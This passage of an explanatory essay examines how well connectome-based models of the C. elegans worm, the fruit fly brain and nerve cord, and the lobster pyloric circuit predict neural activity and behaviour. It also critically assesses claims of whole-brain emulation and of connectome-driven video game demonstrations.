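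In the same year, *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) presented a draft map of this wireless network. The map combines data on which neurons make each peptide, which have a receptor for it, and where the cells lie. The average neuron has more peptide links than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter. These are possible links, since the map does not show when a neuron releases a peptide or how much of it arrives. At least one prediction from the map has matched an experiment. The map indicated that AVD neurons respond to the peptides they release, so the left and right AVD neurons should also affect each other. Three of the four mapped worms have no wired connection between the two, and the fourth has a very weak one. Stimulating the right AVD neuron nevertheless activated the left one in ordinary worms, but not in the mutants.

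### Different groups and different hubs

A connectome could predict individual responses poorly and still show how the network is organised. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues examined this possibility in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in *PRX Life* in 2025). They treated the 188 head neurons as two networks, one linked by synapses and direct electrical contacts and the other by the functional connections in the atlas. A program then sorted the neurons in each network into groups with similar patterns of connection.

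The program found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signalling. Dvali and colleagues compared the two groupings with a score that is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The score was 0.105. Forcing the program to make the same number of groups in both networks gave scores even closer to 0, so the mismatch was not simply a result of dividing one network more finely than the other.

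The neurons of the pharynx, the muscular organ the worm eats with, were an exception. They formed their own group in both networks, probably because only two synaptic connections join them to the rest of the nervous system. Even so, they exchanged more signals with other groups than one would expect from the wiring.

The most highly connected neurons also differed between the wiring and the signalling. Each had a "rich club" of hubs that connect heavily to one another, but only the left and right AVE neurons, which help the worm move backwards, belonged to both. Across all the neurons, the number of wired connections correlated only weakly with the number of functional ones (r = 0.22).

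These differences partly reflect how often the experimenters measured each neuron. The more often they observed a neuron, the more functional connections they tended to find (r = 0.71), though Dvali and colleagues calculate that this cannot account for the hubs. The number of groups also depends on the method and the data. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024), Emmons applied a different method to the wiring of the whole animal, including its muscles, and found ten groups, which he could relate to broad kinds of behaviour. Hubs in the wiring do seem to matter for some purposes. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites recordings in which inhibiting several hub neurons disrupted correlations across the whole brain.

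The connectome lists direct connections and the atlas measures total effects, so the two can differ even in a network that signals only through its synapses. A mismatch between them therefore doesn't show that activity has little to do with wiring. Suppose neuron A excites B with a strength of 0.5, and B excites C with the same strength. No synapse joins A to C, yet stimulating A changes C by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose A still excites B as before, but B inhibits C with a strength of 0.5 and A also excites C directly with a strength of 0.25. The direct effect is +0.25 and the effect through B is −0.25, so C's total response is zero even though it has a synapse from A.

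If W is a table of all the direct strengths in a simple linear network, the total effects of holding neurons active are:

T = W + W² + W³ + …

W² adds the effects that travel through one other neuron, W³ adds those that travel through two, and so on, provided that the effects shrink along the way. T can look very different from W, even though W determines it. So even without wireless signalling, two neurons can share a group in the atlas but not in the connectome. For example, in the connectome the worm's smell and taste neurons are grouped separately from the neurons that start its movements, but the two sets mostly share a group in the atlas, presumably because a route from sensation to movement runs between them.

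### Learning the strengths from recordings

If the connectome determines which neurons can affect each other directly, researchers could try to learn the strengths of those effects from recordings. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues did this in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint from November 2024. Leifer's laboratory had also produced the atlas.

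Their model is connectome-constrained, meaning that a connectome fixes which connections exist while a program learns other parameters. In its simplest form, such a model is:

x(t + 1) = Wx(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at one moment, and u(t) is the stimulation. W can have nonzero entries only where the connectome has a connection. The program adjusted those entries to fit recordings from some of the worms in the atlas. Creamer and colleagues then stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of worms they had left out of the fitting.

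The model's predictions matched the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as the worms' responses matched one another. It also captured responses between neurons that aren't directly connected, by passing signals through other cells. Given recordings of only some neurons, it accurately predicted the activity of the others.

The researchers also fitted models to scrambled wiring diagrams that allowed the same proportion of connections, and those models did much worse. The Transmitter reports that a model with no connectome constraint also did poorly.

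The unconstrained model probably failed because it had too little data. It could have matched the constrained model exactly by setting every connection missing from the connectome to zero, but it had to estimate the strengths of all 35,156 possible directed connections between the 188 head neurons, which gave it many more ways to fit noise. Dvali and colleagues counted 3,250 of those connections in the wiring. If this explanation is right, the connectome helps by ruling out most connections, which leaves fewer strengths to estimate, and an unconstrained model could catch up with enough recordings. The result therefore shows that wiring is very useful with the amount of data now available, which is a weaker claim than Varshney and colleagues' guess that it is necessary.

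A scrambled connectome is a fair control only if the model using it is tuned as carefully as the model using the real one. Yeyuan Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, warns that modellers often tune properties the connectome doesn't specify, such as how excitable the neurons are, until the real wiring works, and then give the scrambled versions the same settings. In tests on three models of fly circuits, not every apparent advantage of the real wiring remained after a fairer comparison. Creamer and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this problem by training a separate model for each scrambled diagram, with the diagram constraining what that model could learn.

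There is also a theoretical reason to expect wiring and recordings to work well together. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar imagine a "teacher" network that stands for the brain and a "student" network that has the same connections but unknown neuron properties. They show mathematically that the student can often behave quite differently from the teacher despite the shared wiring. Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons can remove most of this difference, so that the student also predicts the activity of the unrecorded neurons, but only if the connectome is known.

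There was already some evidence that the worm's wiring helps predict its neural activity. In *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) fitted a model constrained by the worm's wiring diagram to recordings from worms sensing chemicals. It predicted the activity of neurons withheld from the fit better than models without the constraint did.

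This largely explains why the 2023 attempt failed and the 2024 one succeeded. A connectome narrows the possible direct effects, recordings supply their strengths and signs, and neither is enough with the data researchers have. It doesn't explain everything, because Randi and colleagues had also fitted strengths and signs to the real wiring and still got a poor match. They used simplifying assumptions, whereas Creamer and colleagues fitted a model of how activity changes over time. The two teams also measured the match differently. Like the mouse model's scores, the 92% allows for how much the animals' own responses vary, so the raw match with the worms could be much lower.

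### What happened to the wireless signals?

Creamer and colleagues also let their model use connections outside the connectome, but its predictions did not improve. This is surprising if peptides carry as many signals as the wireless map allows. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that a wireless signal may still be very important for a particular connection, and that differences between worms could make the total amount of wireless signaling look smaller than it is.

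The worm's wiring is so dense that a few steps lead from almost any neuron to any other. A model fitted to reproduce URX's response to RID using only wired connections can therefore strengthen some roundabout path until its output matches the data. Such a how-possibly model would correctly predict the response in an ordinary worm but get the mechanism wrong.

Researchers can use the mutants to check this. If a model fitted to ordinary worms attributes RID's effect to synapses, the effect should persist in a simulated worm that can't release peptides, but in real mutants it shrinks or disappears. Neurobiologist Hannes Buelow, who was not involved in the work, raised a similar worry, telling The Transmitter that researchers can't tell where the causality in the model is coming from. He suggested testing the model on part of the sensory system, where the pathways are already fairly well understood.

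### Simulated worms that move

None of these models has a body. OpenWorm, the volunteer project that Haspel and colleagues praised, has built one from simulated particles, with muscles that contract and a fluid to push against. The body swims and crawls convincingly, but in its best-known demonstrations a programmed wave of contractions drives the muscles. These demonstrations test the physics of the body and provide little evidence about whether the connectome would generate the wave.

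BAAIWorm, which researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, connects a simulated brain to a simulated body. The brain has 136 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, and the soft body moves in a three-dimensional fluid. The simulated worm senses an attractive substance and zigzags towards it, much as real worms do.

Its developers took the neurons' shapes and connections from anatomical data. They fitted the ion channels to electrical recordings from a handful of neurons and used the same settings for the rest. They also tuned the connection strengths until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in calcium recordings, and they fitted the link between the motor neurons and the muscles.

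They had little choice about most of this. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* notes that the vast majority of models of the worm's nervous system give every neuron the same properties, because nobody has measured the electrical properties of most of the neurons. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* cites a gene-expression atlas that covers 128 classes of neuron, but the electrical recordings it cites come from a few well-studied cells. Modellers can't work out how much current each channel carries just from knowing which channel genes a cell uses.

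BAAIWorm has so many fitted parameters that its zigzag path is fairly weak evidence that its simulated neurons work like real ones. It does well on the engineer's test of understanding. Researchers could also test it as an explanation by stimulating its neurons one at a time and comparing the results with the atlas.

Smaller simulations already allow this kind of comparison. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models only the core neurons that switch the worm between forward and backward movement, and compares the model's responses to stimulation with those in the atlas. Without stimulation, the model's forward neurons settled at higher activity than its reversal neurons, a bias towards forward movement that other researchers have also found in the worm's network.

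### Why identical worms respond differently

The worms in the atlas were genetically identical, but their responses varied. For most pairs of neurons, the second neuron responded to only some stimulations of the first, and the size, timing and even the sign of the response varied. Some of this variation arose because the stimulated neuron itself reacted more strongly on some occasions. When Randi and colleagues accounted for that, the responses of many pairs still varied, both between worms and within the same worm.

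Differences in wiring and gene expression may be partly responsible, and a worm's internal state and recent experience probably matter too. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* (2025) points out that worms can learn within a minute, so a map averaged over many trials cannot show how neurons' influence on one another changes from moment to moment. Some worms also roam more than others throughout their lives. Dvali suspects that changing states explain some of the missing hubs, since a neuron with many synapses may be active only in certain circumstances, and a worm held still under a microscope experiences few of them.

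Nobody has yet shown how much each of these causes contributes. Even known differences in wiring have so far done little to predict differences in activity. Yemini told The Transmitter that he and his colleagues have unpublished data in which the wiring differences between male and hermaphrodite worms do not match the differences in their brain activity.

A score like Creamer and colleagues' 92% doesn't address this problem, because it measures the model against what worms have in common. A model could score 100% without explaining why a neuron responds in one worm but not in a genetically identical one. To find out why, researchers would probably need the single-animal datasets that Boyden and Körding propose to collect.

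## What has the fruit fly's wiring diagram explained?

The worm's connectome became much more useful once researchers could fit a model to recordings of its neurons. The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, and nobody has stimulated the fly's neurons one by one on the scale of the worm atlas. But in October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton University, published the connectome of one female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Two papers in *Nature* that autumn tested how much a model could predict from wiring without using any recordings. One modeled the whole brain without training, while the other modeled part of the visual system and trained the parameters that the wiring didn't determine.

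### A whole brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Such a unit adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Hodgkin and Huxley had calculated how a spike arises from the flow of sodium and potassium, but here the program simply registers a spike whenever a neuron's voltage reaches −45 millivolts. Each neuron i has two equations:

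T dvᵢ/dt = gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)

τ dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ

Here vᵢ is neuron i's voltage and V₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. The input gᵢ, also in millivolts, pulls the voltage away from rest. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage follows the input, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast the input fades. When another neuron j spikes, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds the connection strength wⱼᵢ to gᵢ. After neuron i spikes, its voltage returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

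The connectome supplies the strengths:

wⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W

W, the effect of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain. Suppose neuron j has 100 synapses onto neuron i. A spike in j adds 27.5 millivolts to gᵢ, but this input fades faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. Neuron i needs a rise of 7 millivolts to reach its threshold, so two such spikes arriving together would make it fire.

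The plus or minus sign depends on the transmitter each neuron releases, which another program had predicted for every synapse. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. This rule is fairly rough, because glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and about 24% of the neurons release it. Another 7% release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose effects a plus sign describes poorly.

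W was the only free parameter, and all the other numbers came from earlier measurements and models. The researchers set W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and assumed that neurons don't fire without input. They left out the neurons' shapes, direct electrical contacts, peptides and internal states such as hunger.

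### Tests on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, so an experimenter can tell whether MN9 is active by watching the fly. Feeding was a good first test because the brain map includes both the taste neurons and the motor neurons. For most other movements, the commands leave the brain through neurons that are only partly included in the map.

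Switching on the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 simulations after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths. However, they had chosen W to suit the real wiring, so a shuffled brain might have done better with its own value of W. Yeyuan Liu warns about this kind of comparison. The tests against living flies are stronger evidence.

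Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten to respond to sugar normally, and the model identified three of those five.

Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region, first in the model and then with light in live flies. In the model, 11 types activated MN9 at the standard setting. Ten of those 11 made live flies extend the proboscis, as did four of the other 95.

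The most impressive result concerned Ir94e neurons, taste neurons that respond to low levels of salt, among other things. Earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to salt. In the model they inhibited MN9, and when the researchers activated them in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that strong bitter signals would stop the response to very sweet food but strong Ir94e signals would not.

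Silencing experiments produced similar results. Of six neurons that the model predicted flies need to drink water, five reduced the response when silenced. Of five neurons that responded to water in the model but were not needed for drinking, four were not needed in the fly either.

The second circuit makes a fly groom its antennae when something disturbs them. Starting only from the antenna's touch neurons and the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, the model identified members of every cell type that earlier experiments had placed in the circuit. It also predicted that only one of two groups of touch neurons, JO-CE and not JO-F, would strongly activate a neuron called aBN1, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone would not have shown this difference, because both groups connect directly to aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. The model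 suggests that JO-F neurons also excite three inhibitory cells, which cancel JO-F's direct effect on aBN1, as happened in the three-neuron example for the worm. Shiu and colleagues have not yet tested that explanation in flies.

### Was the model 95% accurate?

Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The paper's figure is 91%, based on the 164 predictions that the researchers could compare with experiments. The paper uses 95% when comparing versions of the model with one another. For instance, 95% of the predictions stayed the same when the researchers raised W by 30%. Futurism's figure may also come from the test of 106 cell types, in which the model was right about 101, or 95%.

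That test is easy to score well on. Only 14 of the 106 types made flies extend the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for about 87% of them. It is more informative that the model identified ten of the 14 with only one false positive. Shiu and colleagues recognise the problem and report that accuracy without this test was 84%.

Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the simulation. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, which may normally hold back the feeding circuit. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to depend on peptides. When the researchers blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process them, the flies' response to sugar fell as if Usnea had been silenced.

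The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory, bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the rate of false alarms among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. So the model's best discovery depends on a general guess about a transmitter, although that guess had experimental support and worked well here.

These results look much better than the first attempt to predict the worm's activity from its wiring, but the worm researchers tried to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits that lead quickly from a sensation to a movement. Shiu and colleagues say their model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and cite the worm experiments as a reason to expect poor results in circuits that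 rely on signals outside the synapses.

Despite those limits, researchers can silence one cell in the model, see which others change, and find the same cell in a real fly, which they could not do with the neural foundation model of the mouse.

### Training the fly's wiring to detect motion

Some computations depend on timing, which a connectome does not record. To detect motion, for example, a circuit has to compare what is at one point now with what was at a neighboring point a moment ago. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) used training to supply the missing information.

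The fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a nearly identical column of cells behind it. Lappalainen and colleagues combined detailed maps of a few columns and repeated the result 721 times. Their model had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many neurons in this part of the brain do not spike, so each neuron in the model sends a signal that grows with its voltage.

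The strength of a connection was again the number of synapses multiplied by a sign and by the effect of a single synapse, W. Shiu and colleagues used one value of W for the whole brain, but this model had a separate value for each pair of connected cell types, about 600 in all. Each cell type also had its own resting voltage and speed of response. The model therefore had 734 unknown parameters, compared with well over a million if the researchers had needed to estimate every possible connection.

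They trained these parameters on a motion-detection task. The simulated eye received video clips, and a second network, the decoder, used the simulated neurons' activity to estimate which way each part of the image was moving. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the decoder's errors. Detecting motion requires comparing the image across time, and the decoder received the neurons' activity at only a single instant, so the simulated fly circuit had to make that comparison.

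The researchers trained the model without recordings from flies, so they could save all the recordings for testing. They trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared the ten that did best on the task with the results of 26 published studies.

Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the cell types in the model. The typical response across the ten best versions of the model matched the experiments for all 32, and the single best version matched them for 30. The fly's best-known motion detectors are T4 neurons, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 neurons, which respond to moving dark ones. Each has four subtypes, one for each of four directions. The models reproduced this pattern and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into T4 and T5 have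 no preferred direction.

The model's mechanism was largely the one experimenters had found. An edge moving in a T4 cell's preferred direction reaches the cell's excitatory inputs first, and inhibition from a neighbouring position arrives too late to stop the response. When an edge moves the other way, excitation and inhibition overlap. The model made some errors, such as predicting the opposite of the real response in a cell type called Tm4.

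### What happens without the wiring?

Lappalainen and colleagues repeated the work with models that had less information. These comparisons show fairly clearly what the wiring and the training each contributed.

| Information in the model | Prefers brighter or dimmer light | Whether T4 and T5 prefer a direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on motion | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
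| Full wiring, random values for the unknowns | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections between individual cells and their signs but no synapse counts, trained on motion | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained on motion | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The network reproduced neurons' preferences for brighter or dimmer light without any training. These preferences mostly follow from which connections excite and which inhibit, presumably because each inhibitory step between the eye and a neuron reverses the preference. Reproducing direction preferences also required training. The wiring shows that a T4 cell receives excitation from one place and inhibition from beside it, but not which arrives first, and the network learned that timing by training on the motion task. Training could not make up for missing wiring. Given only a list of which cell types connect, the network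 could still learn the task, but its neurons did not behave like the fly's.

So the success depended on both strategies. The researchers first measured the parts, then used black-box learning methods to find what they could not measure. (Creamer and colleagues' worm model did something similar but was trained on recordings instead of a task.) They also needed to know the circuit's task, and they could train it on motion only because decades of experiments had shown that it detects motion. Krakauer and colleagues say this kind of knowledge should come first. Nobody can yet specify a training task for much of the fly's brain.

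Training on the task did not fully determine how the circuit's neurons behaved. The 50 trained versions fell into three groups according to the direction preference of one T4 subtype, T4c. It preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in the fly, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The group that matched the fly had the lowest average error on the task, 5.297, but the group with the reversed preference averaged 5.316, less than 0.4% higher. The decoder was trained alongside the circuit, so it could probably learn to use a reversed signal almost as well as a correct one.

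Lappalainen and colleagues found that the first two groups also disagreed about Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4. In the versions where T4c preferred the wrong direction, Mi4 and Mi9 had their responses to light and dark swapped. An experimenter who measured only T4c could therefore discard the wrong versions and learn what Mi4 and Mi9 do without recording from them.

### One wiring diagram, several patterns of activity

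*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) generalises this finding with a theory of teacher and student networks. Even when we know a network's wiring and the task it performs, we often can't predict its activity until we record a few of its neurons. A network of two neurons shows how this works.

Suppose a lamp excites neuron A, A excites neuron B, and B inhibits A. The connectome gives the strength of both connections as 1, but not how excitable each neuron is. Call these unknown excitabilities a and b. If the lamp supplies an input of 10, the neurons settle where:

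A = a(10 − B)

B = bA

For now, a is 1. If b is 0.25, A settles at 8 and B at 2. If b is 4, A settles at 2 and B at 8. The wiring is the same in both cases, but the activity is reversed.

Now an experimenter records A and finds that it is 8. B must then be 2, because only B could have reduced A from 10. The experimenter can infer this without recording B or measuring its excitability. Without the connectome, the same recording would not be enough to infer B, because some other cell could have reduced A.

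One recording is not always enough. If a is also unknown, A could settle at 8 with a at 1 and b at 0.25, or with a at 4 and b at 1. B would be at 2 in the first case and at 8 in the second. The experimenter could tell the two cases apart by silencing B, after which A would rise to 10 in the first and to 40 in the second. She could also measure how fast A rises just after the lamp comes on, before B responds, because that speed depends on a but not on b.

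A real brain has far more unknowns, but recording a neuron over time and across many stimuli also supplies far more equations than one steady value does. The wiring helps most when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring but not its other parameters, then trained the copy on the same task. Activity in the copy and the original typically had a correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80% did, because many more combinations of connection strengths could perform the task. When they also gave the copy rough estimates of those strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

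The motion circuit was a favourable case because fly wiring is sparse and synapse counts give a rough guide to the strength of connections. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out another advantage: fly brains are wired much alike, and this wiring drives much of what flies do, whereas more of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning.

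### Adding the nerve cord

The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. In September 2026, *Cell* published a connectome of a male fly that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. The Janelia Research Campus, Google and other partners produced this map, which has about 166,700 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections.

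SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes a map of about 160,000 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, which teams led from Harvard and Princeton published in June 2026, before the male map. They concluded that circuits near the body parts involved often control a behaviour, and that the brain has no single command centre. The male map allows the first comparison between the sexes at the level of synapses, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Researchers can now look for wiring behind differences in courtship and fighting.

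These maps mainly help experimenters decide which neurons to study. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* quotes Inês de Haan Vicente, who worked on a companion study of taste, calling her team's wiring diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool". For example, a researcher studying how taste affects walking can trace the neurons that link the two and choose which to silence.

Simulation can narrow the choice much further. Walking depends on a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input, and nobody knew how such a circuit was arranged in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated the nerve cord in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (2026), activating one at a time the neurons that carry commands from the brain. The strongest driver of rhythmic leg activity was DNg100, which experimenters already knew as a command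 neuron for walking. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they reached a minimal circuit of three neurons, one inhibitory and two excitatory, that still produced the rhythm.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a complete simulation would be as hard to understand as the brain itself. The simulation was large, but it led to a theory small enough to sketch by hand, about particular cells that an experimenter can find in a fly.

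### Virtual flies that walk and eat

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the simulation the first whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours in a body, and wrote that the fly was "a copy of a biological brain", not a program trained to imitate one.

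Eon's brain model was mostly earlier work. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the code Eon published was based on a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between the brain and the body. Shiu is a senior scientist at Eon. The body was an existing simulation from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne.

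Eon used the FlyWire map, which contains no motor neurons for the legs. The simulated brain could at most produce the kind of commands that a real brain sends down the neck. Something other than the connectome must have turned those commands into coordinated steps. Until other researchers can examine the unreleased link, nobody outside the company can say how much of the walking came from the fly's wiring.

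*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which Shiu helped to write, sets a stricter standard. It defines a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as one that also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. It recommends tests that include both behaviour in a body and responses to controlled perturbations. Eon's brain model has passed some perturbation tests for feeding and grooming. A video of a walking fly is weak evidence about internal causes, and it doesn't support Wissner-Gross's claim that a mouse is now a question "of scale, not of kind". A model of a mouse would have far more unknown parameters, and a mouse's brain depends more on learning.

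An experiment published that August shows how misleading realistic movement can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the connectome of a *C. elegans* worm to a simulated fly's body. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's senses, and the researchers trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The simulated fly walked much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot explain how to walk on six of them, and the trained network must have learned to do this.

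### Flies that play video games

Within days of the male map's release in September, programmers had connected it to computer games. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes several of these projects. Alex Wormuth fed frames from the shooting game Doom into simulated sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control the player. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine neurons as a punishment. Jessica Paquette used the connectome to steer Mario, who often ran into walls. Others used it to play Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game where players slice blocks in time to music.

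Leong thinks these demonstrations help to show that the map is useful. Mineault, who looked at how they work, enjoyed them but was much less convinced. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The person behind the Beat Saber demonstration said that it was overtrained on one song, did not work on others, and made little use of what the fly saw.

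Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the strengths of the connectome's own connections until the system played well. In those cases, Mineault says, the connectome is "beside the point". Engineers have long known that a fixed network with random connections can perform useful tasks if they train an output layer to read it, so a good score does not show that the fly's particular wiring mattered. A connectome also doesn't specify how dopamine changes a synapse, so any learning from the punishment signal in Doom would have depended on a rule that the programmer supplied.

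Lappalainen and colleagues also trained connection strengths within a connectome and attached a decoder to it, so the technique itself is not the problem. They kept the measured signs and synapse counts, which left only 734 parameters to adjust, and used a decoder that could not detect motion by itself. They judged the model by whether its neurons behaved like a fly's, and showed that it got worse when they removed wiring. The game demonstrations have mostly been judged by whether the game looks right.

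The programmers could run similar checks. They could replace the fly's connectome with a scrambled one or a worm's, retrain the input and output layers for just as long, and see whether the score falls. They could also stimulate a neuron in the virtual fly and compare the effect with that of stimulating the same neuron in a real fly, as Shiu and colleagues did for 106 cell types.

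## Does more biological detail bring more understanding?

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model of the fly brain the same electrical properties, and it still predicted a good deal about feeding. Researchers who study mammals have often done the opposite, simulating neurons with realistic branches and many kinds of ion channel. They expect that a faithful enough copy will behave like the tissue and help to explain it. Whether this works depends partly on how much the exact values of those details matter, and some of the best evidence on that comes from a circuit of about ten neurons.

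### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in turn. In lobsters, a full cycle lasts about 1.5 seconds. The pacemaker neurons fire first and inhibit the other two groups, LP and PY. When the pacemaker's burst ends, the inhibited neurons rebound and fire, LP first and then PY.

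Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit as three model neurons linked by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different amounts of the various ion channels. Four of the synapses could have five different strengths and the other three could have six. The strengths ranged from zero to a level that almost fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. The number of possible circuits is therefore:

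(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Simulating all the circuits took several months. In 20% of them, the three neurons fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the lobsters' normal range.

Those circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to as strong as the simulation allowed. Even among 534 circuits that matched one fast rhythm to within 10% on every feature, most synapses covered the full range. This is an example of degeneracy, in which different sets of parts or parameter values produce the same behaviour.

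A few properties did matter. The synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak in the successful circuits, as it is in the animal. The pacemaker largely set the speed. It inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast synapse and a slow one, and the order of the bursts depended on how soon each neuron recovered. In successful circuits, the fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong, so LP recovered first. Physiologists had found the same arrangement in real animals.

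That explanation is short enough to reason with, although it came from 20 million simulations. Prinz and colleagues could find it because they knew what rhythm the circuit should produce and could see what the simulations that produced that rhythm had in common.

The simulations show which circuits could work, but not which of them lobsters have. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to examine the claim that real circuits vary this widely. Prinz and colleagues themselves point out that a real circuit must also keep working when chemicals change its neurons and synapses, which could rule out many of the successful combinations.

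Living cells do vary, though. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs and found that each varied three- to fourfold. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, connected living stomatogastric neurons to a simulated partner and found that suitable conductances could make up for such differences. So degeneracy is probably real in these animals, even if they use only part of the range that the simulations allow.

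### Why an average neuron can fail

Modellers often measure each property in several animals and build a model neuron from the averages. Golowasch and colleagues showed how this can go wrong. They created 2,000 model neurons with random amounts of five conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. When they built a new neuron from the average conductances of those 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

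To fire again within a burst, the model neuron needs enough potassium current to reset its voltage and then enough sodium current to start another spike. Some of the 164 neurons fired only once because they had little sodium conductance, and others because they had little potassium conductance. The average neuron had a moderate amount of both, which was enough for three spikes. Using the standard deviation as well as the average didn't help much. The researchers sampled 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances, and only 28% of them fired once per burst.

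Averaging worked for the neurons that fired several spikes, but the averages alone don't show when it will fail. Golowasch and colleagues therefore recommend measuring several properties in the same cell, even though this is difficult. The same limitation is a good argument for Boyden and Körding's plan to collect molecules, wiring and activity from the same worm.

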